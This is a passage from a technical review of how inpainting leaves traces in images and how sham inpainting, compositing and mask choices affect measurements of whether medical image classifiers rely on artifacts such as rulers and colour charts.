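Post-processing can reduce some of these traces. In *A Biophysically-Conditioned Generative Framework for 3D Brain Tumor MRI Synthesis* (2025), fills for brain scans had slight texture mismatches and imperfect transitions near the edge of the mask. Histogram equalisation corrected the overall intensity by adjusting the distribution of brightness values. Poisson blending reduced the seam by shifting the fill's brightness to match its surroundings while keeping its internal contrasts, though neither method restores missing grain.

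### The autoencoder round trip

Latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion leave a trace across the whole image, because their autoencoder compresses the photograph and then reconstructs every pixel. Random grain has no pattern the encoder can use to compress it, so most of it is lost.

*AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu, 2026) provides the most thorough measurement of this effect. They built a benchmark of 30,000 triplets from four collections of everyday photographs: faces, street scenes, indoor rooms and a general set. Each triplet contains a real photograph, a version inpainted with one of three latent diffusion models, and a copy of the inpainted version with the original pixels restored outside the mask, a step they call Inpainting Exchange. Half of the masks cover less than about 4% of the image. They applied the same JPEG compression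 to all three versions so that file format could not explain any difference.

Nebioglu and colleagues measured how much the power spectrum outside the mask changed from the original at each stage, to find out where the trace comes from.

| Stage | Spectral distance outside the mask | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Encode and decode only | 17.9 | 97.3% |
| Diffusion added, latent outside the mask held fixed | 18.2 | 98.9% |
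| Complete inpainting | 18.4 | 100% |
| After compositing | 0.0 | 0% |

Encoding and decoding the image with the autoencoder causes nearly all of the change to pixels outside the mask, so preserving the latent there is not enough to preserve the pixels.

Nebioglu and colleagues explain the loss with the same argument about conditional means, applied to the whole image instead of a hole. An autoencoder trained on squared error leaves out the sensor noise if the latent holds no information about it. They acknowledge that this is an assumption, and that real autoencoders also train on perceptual and adversarial losses. The spectra show that the inpainted images are smoothed but also contain a faint regular grid that the originals lack, so blurring the original photograph would not reproduce the trace.

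They then gave several versions of the images to Corvi2023, which detects AI-generated images by their frequencies. The table shows how many it classified as generated.

| Version | Inside the mask | Outside the mask | Classified as generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photograph | real | original | 1% |
| Encoded and decoded only | real, re-rendered | re-rendered | 91% |
| Inpainted, real content pasted back into the mask | real | re-rendered | 88% |
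| Inpainted | generated | re-rendered | 89% |
| Inpainted, then composited | generated | original | 11% |
| RePaint | generated | original | 10% |

The detector classified 91% of photographs as generated when they had only been encoded and decoded, which adds no invented content. In inpainted images, replacing the fill with real content hardly changed this share (89% to 88%), while restoring the original surroundings lowered it to 11%. Images filled by RePaint, which works on pixels and has no autoencoder, were classified as generated about as often as those with restored surroundings. These results are good evidence that this detector responds mainly to the re-rendered surroundings.

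Other detectors also responded to encoding and decoding alone, although less consistently. One classified 94% of the encoded and decoded photographs as generated, and two others classified 68% and 61% as generated.

Nebioglu and colleagues ran a simpler test that doesn't depend on a pretrained detector. They fitted linear probes, which only weight and add their inputs, to measurements taken outside the mask. The probe using the power spectrum separated real from inpainted images with an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.658 for co-occurrence texture and 0.612 for colour statistics, so at least outside the mask the trace lies mostly in the spectrum. After compositing, every probe had an AUC of 0.500, the same as guessing, because the pixels outside the mask were then identical in both sets.

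The change is sometimes visible. In one example, the mask covered a person's nose and the round trip distorted an eye outside the mask. Nebioglu and colleagues also used a face-recognition network to compare faces before and after inpainting when the mask did not touch the face. The similarity was 0.912, whereas identical faces would score 1.000. By analogy, inpainting over a ruler in the corner of a skin image could slightly alter the mole in the middle. If the classifier then changed its prediction, the cause might be the altered mole rather than the missing ruler.

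The size of the change depends on the photograph and the model. The error from encoding and decoding an image had a correlation of 0.94 with the image's amount of fine detail, so a lesion with a dense pigment network would probably change more than smooth skin. Newer autoencoders lose less information. The remaining difference outside the mask was 2.41 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.63 for FLUX.1, whose latent has 16 channels instead of four, but neither was close to zero.

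The traces inside the mask remain after compositing. On the filled region alone, Corvi2023 distinguished real from generated content with about 75% accuracy, both before and after compositing. A network trained on crops of the filled region reached 89%. The 11% figure for composited images is low partly because most of the masks were small.

Across the complete images, compositing removed about 92% of the spectral difference in the indoor photographs but only 16% in the faces. The pixels outside the mask match the original after compositing, so the difference that remained in the faces must come from the fill and its edge.

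All of these images are everyday photographs, which differ from dermoscopic images in optics, lighting and detail. The detectors were also trained to separate generated images from real ones, which rewards any sensitivity to grain and spectra. Training a classifier on melanomas and moles rewards that sensitivity only if grain happens to correlate with the diagnosis. The 91% therefore shows that a neural network can pick up the trace of a round trip, but not that a diagnostic classifier uses it.

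### Compositing and checking the result

Compositing the filled region onto the original image removes the traces outside the mask with almost no extra work. The edited image then exactly satisfies the formula for a removal counterfactual, even if the inpainting model changed the rest of the image.

Compositing has to take place at the photograph's native resolution. Suppose a photograph is 2,048 pixels wide and the inpainter works at 512. Shrinking the photograph to a quarter of its width and enlarging it again would blur the lesion even without an autoencoder. Enlarging only the fill and pasting it into the original protects the lesion, but the fill then has no detail above 0.125 cycles per pixel, while the skin around it has detail up to 0.5. If the artifact is small enough, a better procedure is to work on a crop:

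1. Cut a 512 × 512 window around the artifact from the full-size photograph, without resizing it.
2. Inpaint the window.
3. Copy only the masked pixels of the result into the photograph.
4. Save the image in a lossless format such as PNG, and load it again.
5. Compute the largest absolute difference between the original and the edited image over all pixels outside the mask. It should be exactly zero.

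The last step catches mistakes that are hard to see. A common one is saving the result as a JPEG, which alters the original pixels in any block that also contains filled ones. Colour conversion and rounding can shift every pixel by a level. Software that resizes the mask and the image differently can leave a strip of re-rendered skin along the edge.

Blending the edge can also make the check fail, because a soft transition that reaches 3 pixels beyond the mask mixes generated values into the original skin. Keeping the transition inside the mask avoids this, as does widening the mask first and reporting the wider version. Nebioglu and colleagues tried seven treatments of the edge, including Poisson blending and soft transitions, and detector accuracy stayed between 53% and 62%, close to guessing. The detectors had therefore not relied mainly on the seam, though a diagnostic classifier might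 respond to it differently.

Diffusers, a widely used programming library, returns the re-rendered image by default, but its `padding_mask_crop` option restores the original background. If researchers report only the model's name, readers can't tell which of the two they used. Results with this option were close but not identical to those with exact compositing, so the check is worth running with `padding_mask_crop` too.

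Adding artificial grain is less effective than compositing. Nebioglu and colleagues removed the noise from inpainted images and added new noise with realistic statistics. This reduced Corvi2023's accuracy from 94% to 83%, whereas compositing reduced it to 55%. They attribute the difference to patterns that random noise cannot reproduce, such as JPEG blocks and the fixed differences in sensitivity between a particular camera's pixels. Added grain may still be the best repair available inside the mask, where the original pixels show the artifact.

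Encoding and decoding the image may soften a ruler's shadow that the mask missed, but compositing copies the original pixels back and restores the shadow in full. Compositing is still preferable, because a residual artifact of known size is easier to find and correct than a small change to every pixel.

Many classifiers shrink their input, often to about 224 × 224 pixels, which removes some of these traces. Shrinking a photograph from 1,120 pixels to 224 removes detail above 0.1 cycles per pixel, including most of the frequencies where missing grain would show. Colour drift and broad changes in texture remain, so it makes sense to run the zero check on the full-size image and then measure the traces inside the mask again on the image the classifier receives. In the smaller image, pixels along the edge of the mask mix filled and original skin, so a thin rim of differences there is normal.

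### Evidence from medical images

Comparisons of noise or power spectra between filled and untouched regions are hard to find for skin photographs, X-rays and tissue slides. Researchers in these fields usually score the whole picture or the content of the fill. *An Encoder-Decoder CNN for Hair Removal in Dermoscopic Images* (2020) applies nine similarity measures to 185 images with known hairless originals. *Diffusion Models in Medical Image Inpainting* (2026) tabulates studies that replace tumours with healthy tissue, and these studies report SSIM, MSE and PSNR. Wiegmann and Ford's result is a reason not to rely on such scores to detect a change in noise.

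The closest measurement outside the mask comes from prostate MRI. In *PCaPaint*, Lippenszky, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained latent diffusion models to draw tumours into scans. They tested the models by redrawing the tumour region in 172 scans of patients with cancer and computing PSNR separately inside and outside that region. Outside it, where nothing should have changed, PSNR ranged from 20.8 to 25.6 dB, depending on the model and the type of scan. If the calculation used the full brightness range, this corresponds to a typical error of 5–9% of that range, or 13 to 23 levels on a scale from 0 to 255.

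That is a large change to tissue that nobody meant to edit, and PSNR doesn't show whether the decoder lost grain, shifted brightness or altered anatomy. Drawing a tumour is a different task from erasing an artifact, but the decoder redraws the surroundings in both. Lippenszky and colleagues improved the scores outside the tumour by using two autoencoders, one for scans with fine anatomical detail and one for smoother scans. This suggests that an autoencoder designed for the type of image does less damage, though compositing would have removed the error altogether.

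Redrawing a whole medical image doesn't always change it this much. *Generative AI-Enhanced Microcalcification Detection in Full-Field Digital Mammography* describes a model that erases tiny calcium deposits from breast X-rays. In the normal regions of 126 mammograms, PSNR was above 50 dB, and only 0.1% of pixels differed from the original by more than one intensity level. This error is far smaller than in the prostate scans, but it could still include a loss of grain if the grain was that faint. Ruling this out would require measuring the noise.

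ArtiFusion, a method for tissue slides that He, He and colleagues introduced in 2023, runs diffusion on pixels and finishes by copying the original pixels back outside the mask. Its successor, *LatentArtiFusion* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2024), needs 0.8 seconds per image instead of 31, but it preserves the clean regions only in the latent and then decodes the whole image with Stable Diffusion's autoencoder. The published procedure therefore doesn't guarantee that the tissue outside the mask stays the same. Copying the original pixels back after decoding would guarantee this and take a tiny fraction of the time saved.

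Studies of inpainted tissue slides can show that a fill is biologically accurate without measuring its fine texture. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models for Image Inpainting of Cell Distributions* compared the density and size of cells in the masked region before and after inpainting, and found an average relative error below 10% even for large holes. *Patch-to-Global* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) filled much larger areas of breast tissue and scored the results with LPIPS and with features from a network trained on pathology images. These measures help judge whether the fill shows the right kind of tissue, but a classifier that responds to fine texture could still distinguish it from real tissue.

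A spectral study could use *MedForge* (2026), which includes 31,990 authentic medical images and 30,892 from which one of ten image editors removed something. Measuring the effect of encoding and decoding is easier, since it needs neither artifacts nor masks. A laboratory can encode and decode a few hundred of its own clean photographs, subtract the originals, and compare the power spectra of the differences on the lesion and on the surrounding skin.

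## Whether classifiers respond to the inpainting itself

The traces that inpainting leaves distort the prediction gap only if the classifier responds to them, so a removal test has to include a measurement of that response on the classifier being tested. The usual method is sham inpainting, in which a tester inpaints a region without an artifact and records how much the output changes. The change comes from the editing, since there was no artifact to remove.

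### Black, grey and blurred fills

Classifiers can react strongly to cruder methods of removal. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out squares of 16 × 16 pixels in ImageNet photographs and gave the results to ResNet-50, a convolutional network. On the intact photographs, its predictions were spread roughly evenly over the 1,000 classes. When a random half of each photograph was blacked out, many predictions fell into a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The network labelled a photograph of a flatworm, for example, as a crossword puzzle. A pattern of black squares looks like a crossword, so the network was probably responding to the mask rather than to what remained of the flatworm.

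Jain and colleagues use the term "missingness bias" for a change in the prediction caused by how something was removed rather than by its absence. ResNet-50's predictions changed quickly even when they blacked out the least important squares of the image first. Once a quarter of the image was black, most of the new predictions bore little relation to the original ones.

This matters for methods that rank parts of an image by covering them. One of these, LIME, covers many random combinations of regions and estimates from the classifier's outputs how much each region contributes. Jain and colleagues ran it on ResNet-50 with eight cover colours. The top-ranked regions for different colours matched hardly more than randomly chosen regions would.

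If a melanoma classifier reacts to a black box, its melanoma probability rises or falls, because it has no unrelated class such as "crossword" to predict. That change looks exactly like reliance on whatever the box covers. In Pewton's experiment, for example, dark corners made a network classify nearly every lesion as melanoma.

Jain and colleagues also removed regions without filling them. A vision transformer divides the image into squares and processes each one as a token, so the researchers could leave out the tokens for an unwanted region. The transformer they tested, ViT-S, usually kept its original prediction even with large parts of the image missing. When the prediction changed, the new class was often related to the original, such as sea slug instead of flatworm.

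Dropping the tokens that cover a ruler can test, without inpainting, whether a transformer relies on rulers, but each token covers a coarse square. In an image 224 pixels wide, a vertical hair 2 pixels thick crosses at least 14 of the 196 squares, so dropping those tokens would discard at least 7% of the image. Convolutional networks need a complete grid of pixels, so they always need something to fill the removed area.

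Inpainting provides a more natural fill. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, compared it with three simpler fills on 1,000 photographs of birds. They outlined each bird with a segmentation network, replaced it using each of the four fills, and ran Inception-v3, another standard classifier, on the results. They also measured how similar each result was to the original with MS-SSIM, a version of SSIM that compares images at several scales.

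| Content in place of the bird | Still classified as the correct bird | MS-SSIM with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited photograph | 92.3% | 1.000 |
| Blurred bird | 26.4% | 0.941 |
| Grey | 13.3% | 0.731 |
| Inpainted background (DeepFill-v1) | 8.9% | 0.707 |
| Random noise | 4.4% | 0.692 |

Blurring does not remove the bird. In a separate test, Agarwal and Nguyen blurred the whole of each of 2,000 photographs, and the classifier's average confidence in the correct class was still 0.32. A blurred ruler would likewise still be a pale band, with the same colour and position as the ruler. Filling the bird with grey leaves its outline, which may explain part of the 13.3%.

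Agarwal and Nguyen conclude that inpainting removes more of the identifying features than blurring or filling with grey does. The table supports this, but by the same measure random noise is the best fill. Accuracy can fall because the bird is gone or because the fill has disrupted the classifier, and the table does not show which happened. Even an accuracy of 8.9% is far above the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. Some backgrounds suggest a particular bird, and some fills may contain traces of one.

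In one of their examples, a classifier gave a photograph of a freight car a probability of 0.832 for the correct class. When they greyed out parts of the background and left the car visible, the probability fell to 0.003. Inpainting the same parts caused a smaller drop. The classifier may use the background to some extent, but the type of fill also affected the result.

### Removing colour charts from skin images

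The closest study of this problem in skin images is by Nauta and colleagues, who tested a classifier with an obvious shortcut. They used 21,804 images from the ISIC archive, 2,506 of malignant lesions and 19,298 of benign ones. Colour charts, which are coloured patches placed on the skin, appeared in 8,973 of the benign images (46%) and none of the malignant ones, so a network could learn to classify any image with a chart as benign.

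The classifier was VGG16, a standard network with weights learned from everyday photographs. Nauta and colleagues kept its feature layers fixed and trained only the final layers on 80% of the skin images. They tested it on the rest and counted a lesion as malignant if the predicted probability of malignancy was above 0.4.

They used GMCNN, the feed-forward inpainter with three parallel branches, for the fill. They took a version trained on celebrity faces and trained it further on chart-free skin images, with random elliptical masks near the edges where charts usually appear. Because it saw no charts in this training, it was unlikely to draw one.

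Removing the charts from benign test images raised the predicted probability of malignancy in 99.7% of them, by 0.268 on average. The mean prediction gap is therefore negative, about −0.27. The prediction changed from benign to malignant in 21.1% of the images, so specificity fell from 0.999 to 0.788.

The reverse experiment supports the same conclusion without inpainting. Nauta and colleagues pasted charts into 361 malignant images, leaving out those where the chart overlapped the lesion. The predicted probability of malignancy fell in 98.9% of the images, and sensitivity dropped from 0.886 to 0.191. There is little doubt that this classifier relied on the charts, but it is unclear how much of the −0.27 came from the editing.

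To test whether inpainting itself changes the predictions, they applied sham inpainting to the chart-free test images, using GMCNN to fill random ellipses. Sensitivity fell from 0.902 to 0.870 and specificity rose from 0.537 to 0.559, so the classifier called more lesions benign. Removing a chart had the opposite effect, shifting predictions towards malignant. If inpainting influenced the chart images in the same way as the chart-free ones, the measured −0.27 slightly understates the reliance on charts.

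The sham result does not show that the classifier noticed the fill as such. The changes in probability centred on zero, with a slight lean towards benign, and only a small fraction of images dropped by 0.2 or more. Nauta and colleagues examined these outliers and found three groups:

- In many, the ellipse covered part of the lesion, so the fill had replaced diagnostic content.
- In a few, it covered ruler markings, which are more common in malignant images in this collection.
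- In a few others, they found no clear reason for the drop.

Only the unexplained drops suggest a reaction to the fill. The drops in images with ruler markings may instead reflect reliance on those markings, which the sham inpainting accidentally removed. A sham region should therefore be free of every artifact, not just the one under study.

The classifier's outputs before editing also differed between the two sets of images. With a chart present, the malignant probability was close to zero, so almost any disturbance could only raise it. This may help explain why the probability rose for 99.7% of the images. It is much less likely to explain an average change of 0.268, because the sham edits changed the probability very little for most images.

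### Sham inpainting where a chart had been

Nauta and colleagues ran another sham test to check whether the inserted charts had lowered the malignant probability by covering something important. In the same malignant images, they inpainted exactly the regions that the charts had covered. In their plots, the changes were much closer to zero than those caused by the charts, so covering that part of the image cannot account for the large drops.

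This sham is better matched than the random ellipses because the image, position and shape are the same as for the inserted chart. It is also a test with a known answer. GMCNN does not receive the pixels under the mask, so if the mask covers the whole chart, the fill is the same whether the mask hides clear skin or the chart. The inpainted image is therefore also the removal counterfactual for the image with the chart.

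Comparing the classifier's outputs for the clean photograph, the version with the chart and the inpainted version would separate its reliance on the chart from the effect of the editing. Nauta and colleagues had all three outputs, but they plotted the comparison and did not report average changes for the inpainted images.

### A classifier trained on inpainted images

A classifier is more likely to react to fills if its training images contain them. Nauta and colleagues tried to remove the shortcut by inpainting every chart in the training set and training a second VGG16 on the result. This left fills in 46% of the benign images and none of the malignant ones, so the second network could learn to associate fills with benign images, as the first had done with charts.

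| Test images | Measure | Original classifier | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart-free, before → after sham inpainting | Sensitivity | 0.902 → 0.870 | 0.868 → 0.793 |
| Chart-free, before → after sham inpainting | Specificity | 0.537 → 0.559 | 0.586 → 0.632 |
| Benign, before → after chart removal | Specificity | 0.999 → 0.788 | 0.999 → 0.993 |
| Malignant, before → after chart insertion | Sensitivity | 0.886 → 0.191 | 0.839 → 0.512 |

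Removing the charts hardly changed the retrained classifier's predictions. The mean absolute gap was 0.044, and only 0.6% flipped. Nauta and colleagues interpret this as a large reduction in the classifier's reliance on charts. They acknowledge that they may have replaced one confounder with another, but see "little evidence" of this because sham inpainting caused no strong bias.

The sham results in the table are less reassuring. Sensitivity fell by 7.5 percentage points in the retrained classifier and 3.2 in the original, while specificity rose by 4.6 and 2.2 points respectively. The shift towards benign predictions was therefore more than twice as large in the retrained classifier, which had seen fills only in benign images, as one would expect if it had partly learned to associate fills with benign lesions.

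The test set contained 492 malignant images, so the drops in sensitivity correspond to about 37 and 16 additional missed cancers. If every changed decision was a newly missed cancer, the difference of 21 would be nearly three standard errors. Some decisions probably changed the other way, which would make the difference less certain.

There are other possible explanations. The retrained classifier may give more lesions a probability near 0.4, so the same small shift would flip more classifications. It may also have come to rely more on rulers once the charts were gone, so that covering a ruler had a larger effect. Finally, the comparison involves only one network of each kind, and even two networks trained on identical data can differ. Mean signed changes in probability from several training runs would resolve much of this uncertainty.

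The retrained classifier also still responded to charts, although it had never seen one in training. Inserting charts into malignant images changed its predicted probability by 0.206 on average and lowered sensitivity from 0.839 to 0.512, but removing charts from benign images changed the probability by only 0.044. Those benign lesions may already have looked clearly benign, leaving little room for a chart to lower the probability further. Or the fill may have pushed predictions towards benign much as the chart had, so replacing one with the other had little effect.

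Cancellation is unlikely to be the main reason. Specificity was 0.993 on benign images with a filled chart and 0.586 on unedited benign images that never had one, a difference of 0.407. Sham inpainting raised specificity by only 0.046. Most of the difference probably comes from other features of the chart images, such as the type of lesion or the camera. Nauta and colleagues suggest that charts may occur more often beside lesions that are easy to recognise as benign.

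Their test on the regions of inserted charts also supports their view, because chart-shaped fills in malignant images caused no large drops. Overall, the evidence rules out a fill shortcut as strong as the original chart shortcut, but the sham results suggest that the retrained classifier had learned a weaker one.

The classifier's feature layers were also fixed, so it could use a trace of inpainting only if features learned from everyday photographs happened to respond to it. Training all the layers would remove that limit. Nauta and colleagues warn that a more sophisticated classifier might learn to recognise fills. They suggest adding randomly inpainted images to the training set, which would help if fills became equally common in benign and malignant images.

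Jain and colleagues took a similar approach with blacked-out squares. Removing a random half of the squares during training made ResNet-50 much less sensitive to missing squares at test time. But training this way produces a new classifier, so it cannot show whether a hospital's existing classifier relies on rulers.

### Subtracting the sham gap

For an existing classifier, one can measure the editing effect with sham inpainting and subtract it from the prediction gap, G = f(x) − f(x′), which is the sum of reliance on the artifact and the editing effect. Take a photograph u that contains no artifact, inpaint a region of it to get u′, and compute the sham gap:

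S = f(u) − f(u′)

Because u has no artifact, it is its own artifact-free photograph. The reliance term is zero and S consists entirely of the editing effect. The sham-corrected gap is the signed mean of G minus the signed mean of S:

corrected gap = mean(G) − mean(S)

If the average editing effect is the same in both sets of images, it cancels and leaves the average reliance.

Here is an invented example. A laboratory removes rulers from 100 images and applies sham inpainting to 100 ruler-free images, using the same inpainter.

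| | Mean output before | Mean output after | Mean gap | Standard deviation of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rulers removed | 0.46 | 0.34 | +0.12 | 0.15 |
| Sham inpainting | 0.38 | 0.33 | +0.05 | 0.08 |

The corrected gap is 0.12 − 0.05 = 0.07, so editing accounts for about 40% of the original gap. The standard errors of the two means are 0.015 and 0.008, which combine to √(0.015² + 0.008²) = 0.017. An approximate 95% interval for the corrected gap is 0.04 to 0.10. The laboratory can still conclude that the classifier relies on rulers, but the effect is smaller than it first appeared. If the sham gap had been −0.05, the corrected gap would have been 0.17.

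The subtraction works only with signed gaps. Suppose a ruler raises the output by 0.03 in every image, and editing raises or lowers it by 0.05 with equal probability. The removal gaps are then +0.08 and −0.02, and the sham gaps are +0.05 and −0.05. Both sets have a mean absolute value of 0.05, so subtracting one from the other gives zero. Subtracting the signed means gives the ruler's actual effect, 0.03.

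This matters for the colour chart study because its main measure was the absolute mean. Flip shares have the same weakness unless one counts flips in each direction separately. Changes in sensitivity and specificity are signed, so they can be corrected by subtracting the effect of sham inpainting. For the original classifier, chart removal lowered specificity by 21.1 points and sham inpainting raised it by 2.2, so the corrected effect is a drop of 23.3 points.

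### When the correction is valid

The correction assumes that the average editing effect is the same for sham edits and real removals. This requires that the masks, positions and images be similar and that the artifact not change the effect of the editing.

The inpainter must generate more content to fill a wide hole than a narrow one, so a wide fill is likely to affect the classifier more. The simplest way to match the masks is to reuse them. For example, the masks used to remove rulers from 100 images can be placed on 100 ruler-free images. Nauta and colleagues matched theirs more loosely, using random ellipses roughly similar to the charts in size and shape. The shape of a mask can itself affect the classifier if it reveals what was removed.

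Inpainting a sham region over a lesion destroys diagnostic content, whereas a real chart usually lies beside the lesion. This mismatch caused many of the large drops in the random-ellipse test. Keeping each mask at its original coordinates helps, but the lesion may be somewhere else in the new image, so the mask's overlap with the lesion also has to match. If the real artifacts cross lesions, as hairs often do, the sham masks should cross them equally often. Subtracting the sham gap is still correct in that case, but the gap then includes the average effect of damaged lesion content as well as any reaction to the fill.

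The images used for sham inpainting should have a similar mix of diagnoses to the images with the artifact, and similar classifier outputs to those the artifact images would get without it. Otherwise the correction can be wrong, as with the retrained classifier in the colour chart study. Removing the charts lowered its specificity by 0.6 points and sham inpainting raised it by 4.6, so the corrected effect would be a drop of 5.2 points. But over 40% of the benign sham images scored above the threshold before editing, and many others may have been close to it. Far fewer of the chart images were probably that close, so the same fill would have changed the classification of fewer of them. The drop of 5.2 points is therefore probably an overestimate.

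A laboratory can avoid this mismatch by making the sham edit in the same photograph, leaving the ruler in place and moving its mask to clear skin. The lesion and camera are then identical, and each image has its own sham gap. However, the ruler still affects the output.

Suppose a classifier returns 0.98 with the ruler and would return 0.70 without it, and that any fill raises the logit by 0.5. The sham fill, which leaves the ruler visible, raises the output by 0.008, from 0.98 to 0.988. The same fill in the ruler's place would raise it by 0.09, from 0.70 to 0.79. The sham therefore underestimates the editing effect by a factor of more than ten. Calculating all the differences in logits removes this particular error, because the fill adds 0.5 in both cases.

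**Interaction with the artifact.** Using logits does not help if the artifact changes the editing effect in some other way. A ruler may cast a shadow outside the mask, which the inpainter extends into the hole. A red chart may tint the skin around it, making the fill pinkish. Clear skin has neither the shadow nor the tint, so the sham gap does not include their effects and the correction does not remove them. The classifier may also respond to a combination that never occurs in the sham images, such as a smooth fill beside a remaining strip of ruler.

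A known-answer test with a pasted artifact can miss the same interactions, since a pasted artifact usually has no natural shadow or colour cast.

### Sham edits that keep the content

Sham inpainting both invents new content and adds whatever trace the inpainter leaves. One can also use an editor to redraw a region while aiming to keep its content the same. Any change in the classifier's output then comes from the trace and from small errors in the redrawing.

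*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) uses such a control. It tests whether eight vision-language models, which answer questions about images, mention in their written reasoning the objects that affected their answers. An image editor removes one object from each photograph. In the control, the same editor redraws the photograph with an instruction to preserve it. Removing an object changed the answers more than redrawing alone did, so the traces left by redrawing cannot explain the whole effect.

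The size of each change was the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities of all possible answers. With two labels, this is the absolute value of the prediction gap. The comparison therefore shows that removal had a larger effect than redrawing, but subtracting the two averages would not give the effect of the object alone.

Unlike a removal, redrawing a backpack as the same backpack does not require the editor to invent the wall behind it. The control therefore includes the effects of passing the image through the model, but not those of a badly invented wall. The same paper addresses this by comparing removals of relevant and irrelevant objects, using a language model to judge whether each object was relevant to the question. Removing an irrelevant object should leave the answer almost unchanged even though the editor has to invent a background,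 so a large change would point to the editing.

For skin images, researchers could redraw the masked region with a latent diffusion model's autoencoder and copy only that region back into the photograph. The region would keep almost the same content but gain the autoencoder's trace. Comparing the result with ordinary sham inpainting in the same place would show roughly how much of the sham gap comes from the trace and how much from invented content.

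In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) went further by replacing the content while keeping the cue, their term for a feature that may influence the prediction. One of their datasets, Waterbirds, consists of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. In the training images, 95% of waterbirds have a water background and 95% of landbirds have a land background, so the background is a strong shortcut. To remove the cue, they replaced a water background with a land one or the reverse. The sham edit used the same mask and procedure but replaced one water background with another.

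They swapped internal values between the network's runs on the original and edited images to find how deep in the network a swap could still undo the background's effect. As further controls, they swapped values in neighbouring regions and in five random regions of the same size. The sham edit and the random regions did not reproduce the pattern found for the cue. This suggests the pattern is specific to the cue, but the result does not measure the prediction gap.

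The design would work well for rulers. An inpainter could fill the same mask once with skin (x′) and once with a new ruler (x″). The difference f(x″) − f(x′) then compares a generated ruler with generated skin in the same photograph, mask and position, which ordinary sham inpainting cannot match all at once. The new ruler may still influence the classifier differently from the original, and the inpainter may leave a stronger trace when it draws sharp tick marks than when it draws plain skin.

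Wang and Lu kept only image pairs in which removing the cue lowered the predicted class's logit by at least 0.5. This makes sense for studying how a network processes cues that matter, but it would invalidate a test of whether a cue matters. Suppose a classifier ignores rulers, and editing shifts its logit at random with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5. About 16% of the pairs would still pass the filter, and selection alone would give them an average drop of 0.76 logits.

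Their other checks come before any result and are safer to adopt. They limited the average change outside the mask to 1/255 of the brightness range, or 3/255 for images they had to segment themselves. They also inspected 100 pairs for each dataset and editing method, looking for visible seams, leftover cues and damaged subjects. If more than 5% failed, they changed the settings and repeated the inspection. Inspection catches visible faults, but a sham edit can also reveal whether a classifier reacts to faults nobody can see.

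### Changing the inpainter

Repeating the removals with a second inpainter is another check on the editing effect. Call the two edited versions of an image x′_A and x′_B. The difference between their prediction gaps is

[f(x) − f(x′_A)] − [f(x) − f(x′_B)] = f(x′_B) − f(x′_A)

Subtracting one gap from the other cancels out both the original image and reliance on the artifact, so any difference between the gaps comes from the editing. If inpainter A gives a mean gap of 0.12 and inpainter B gives 0.06, at least one of them has an average editing effect of 0.03 or more in either direction.

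Agreement between two inpainters is weaker evidence, because it means that they have the same average editing effect, which may not be zero. For example, two networks that both make skin too smooth could give the same wrong gaps. Agarwal and Nguyen replaced DeepFill-v1 with DeepFill-v2 and found no significant change in their overall results, but the two versions come from the same line of models and may well share faults.

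For *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description*, Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026) removed objects from 307 photographs to make 1,306 edited images, then asked people and 19 vision-language models to describe each scene in a sentence. They measured each object's importance by how much the descriptions changed when it was removed. The models agreed with a group of people on the most important object in 57% to 65% of scenes, while two groups of people agreed in 73%.

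The main inpainter was Nano Banana 2, a recent commercial image generator. All 1,306 removals were repeated using the same masks with MAT, an older adversarial network that sometimes leaves visible faults. Every model still agreed with people less often than people agreed with one another, and the models still placed more weight than people did on large, central and eye-catching objects.

This is good evidence that these conclusions do not depend on the peculiarities of one inpainter. It is weaker evidence about individual images, because an object's importance in one scene could change considerably without changing the overall comparison. Wen and colleagues also say that neither the people nor the models detected traces of editing in the Nano Banana 2 images. Their quality check cannot support this, because they asked annotators only whether the object was gone. A model could also respond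 to a trace without mentioning it in its description.

They did examine one trace of the inpainting, changes outside the mask. If removing larger objects disturbed the rest of the picture more, models could seem too sensitive to size. PSNR outside the mask correlated only weakly with the object's size (−0.17), and its relationship to changes in the descriptions was similar for people and for all but one of the models. People are a useful comparison because they are unlikely to notice a faint change in an image's spectrum that a model may respond to.

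A second inpainter is most useful together with sham inpainting. In the earlier example, inpainter A had a mean gap of 0.12 and a sham gap of 0.05. Suppose the laboratory also runs both tests with inpainter B:

| | Mean gap | Mean sham gap | Corrected gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inpainter A | 0.12 | +0.05 | 0.07 |
| Inpainter B | 0.06 | −0.01 | 0.07 |

The uncorrected gaps differ by a factor of two, but the corrected gaps agree, so the sham edits account for the difference between the inpainters. If the corrected gaps had been 0.07 and 0.02, with small standard errors, the sham edits would not have matched the real removals for at least one inpainter. The inpainters could still share an error that the sham edits miss. For example, both might extend a ruler's shadow from outside the mask into the hole.

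## How the size and shape of the mask bias the gap

Sham inpainting can't reveal that a mask missed part of a ruler, because a sham region has no ruler in it. The mask has to cover the whole artifact, including its edges and shadow. The simplest way to ensure this is dilation, which widens the mask by a fixed number of pixels on every side. But a wider mask also replaces more real skin, so a mask that is too tight or too wide can bias the prediction gap.

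### What a tight mask leaves behind

Nauta and colleagues removed colour charts from images of benign lesions using another group's masks. An algorithm had made these masks by dividing each image into patches of similar colour and selecting those that differed enough from average skin. Some masks did not cover the whole chart, probably because the pixels along its edge blend chart and skin. The inpainter might then have used the leftover pixels to fill the hole with the chart's own colour. To prevent this, the team dilated every mask with an ellipse of 9 × 9 pixels, which adds 4 pixels on each side. They chose a size that covered the charts without making the masks much larger. Their results are for this one width, so it is unclear how much the mean gap of −0.27 depends on it.

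If the inpainter rebuilds the chart, the classifier's output stays close to its original value, so the gap moves towards zero. Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) give an example of this in *Inpainting Insights*, where they used LaMa to fill the regions that LIME covers when it ranks parts of an image. In one photograph, the mask covered most of three rose hips but missed their edges, and LaMa rebuilt the hips from what was left. When they widened the mask by 8 pixels, the hips disappeared. In other examples, the classifier's confidence stayed high with the original mask but fell substantially with the wider one. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often inpainters rebuild an object.

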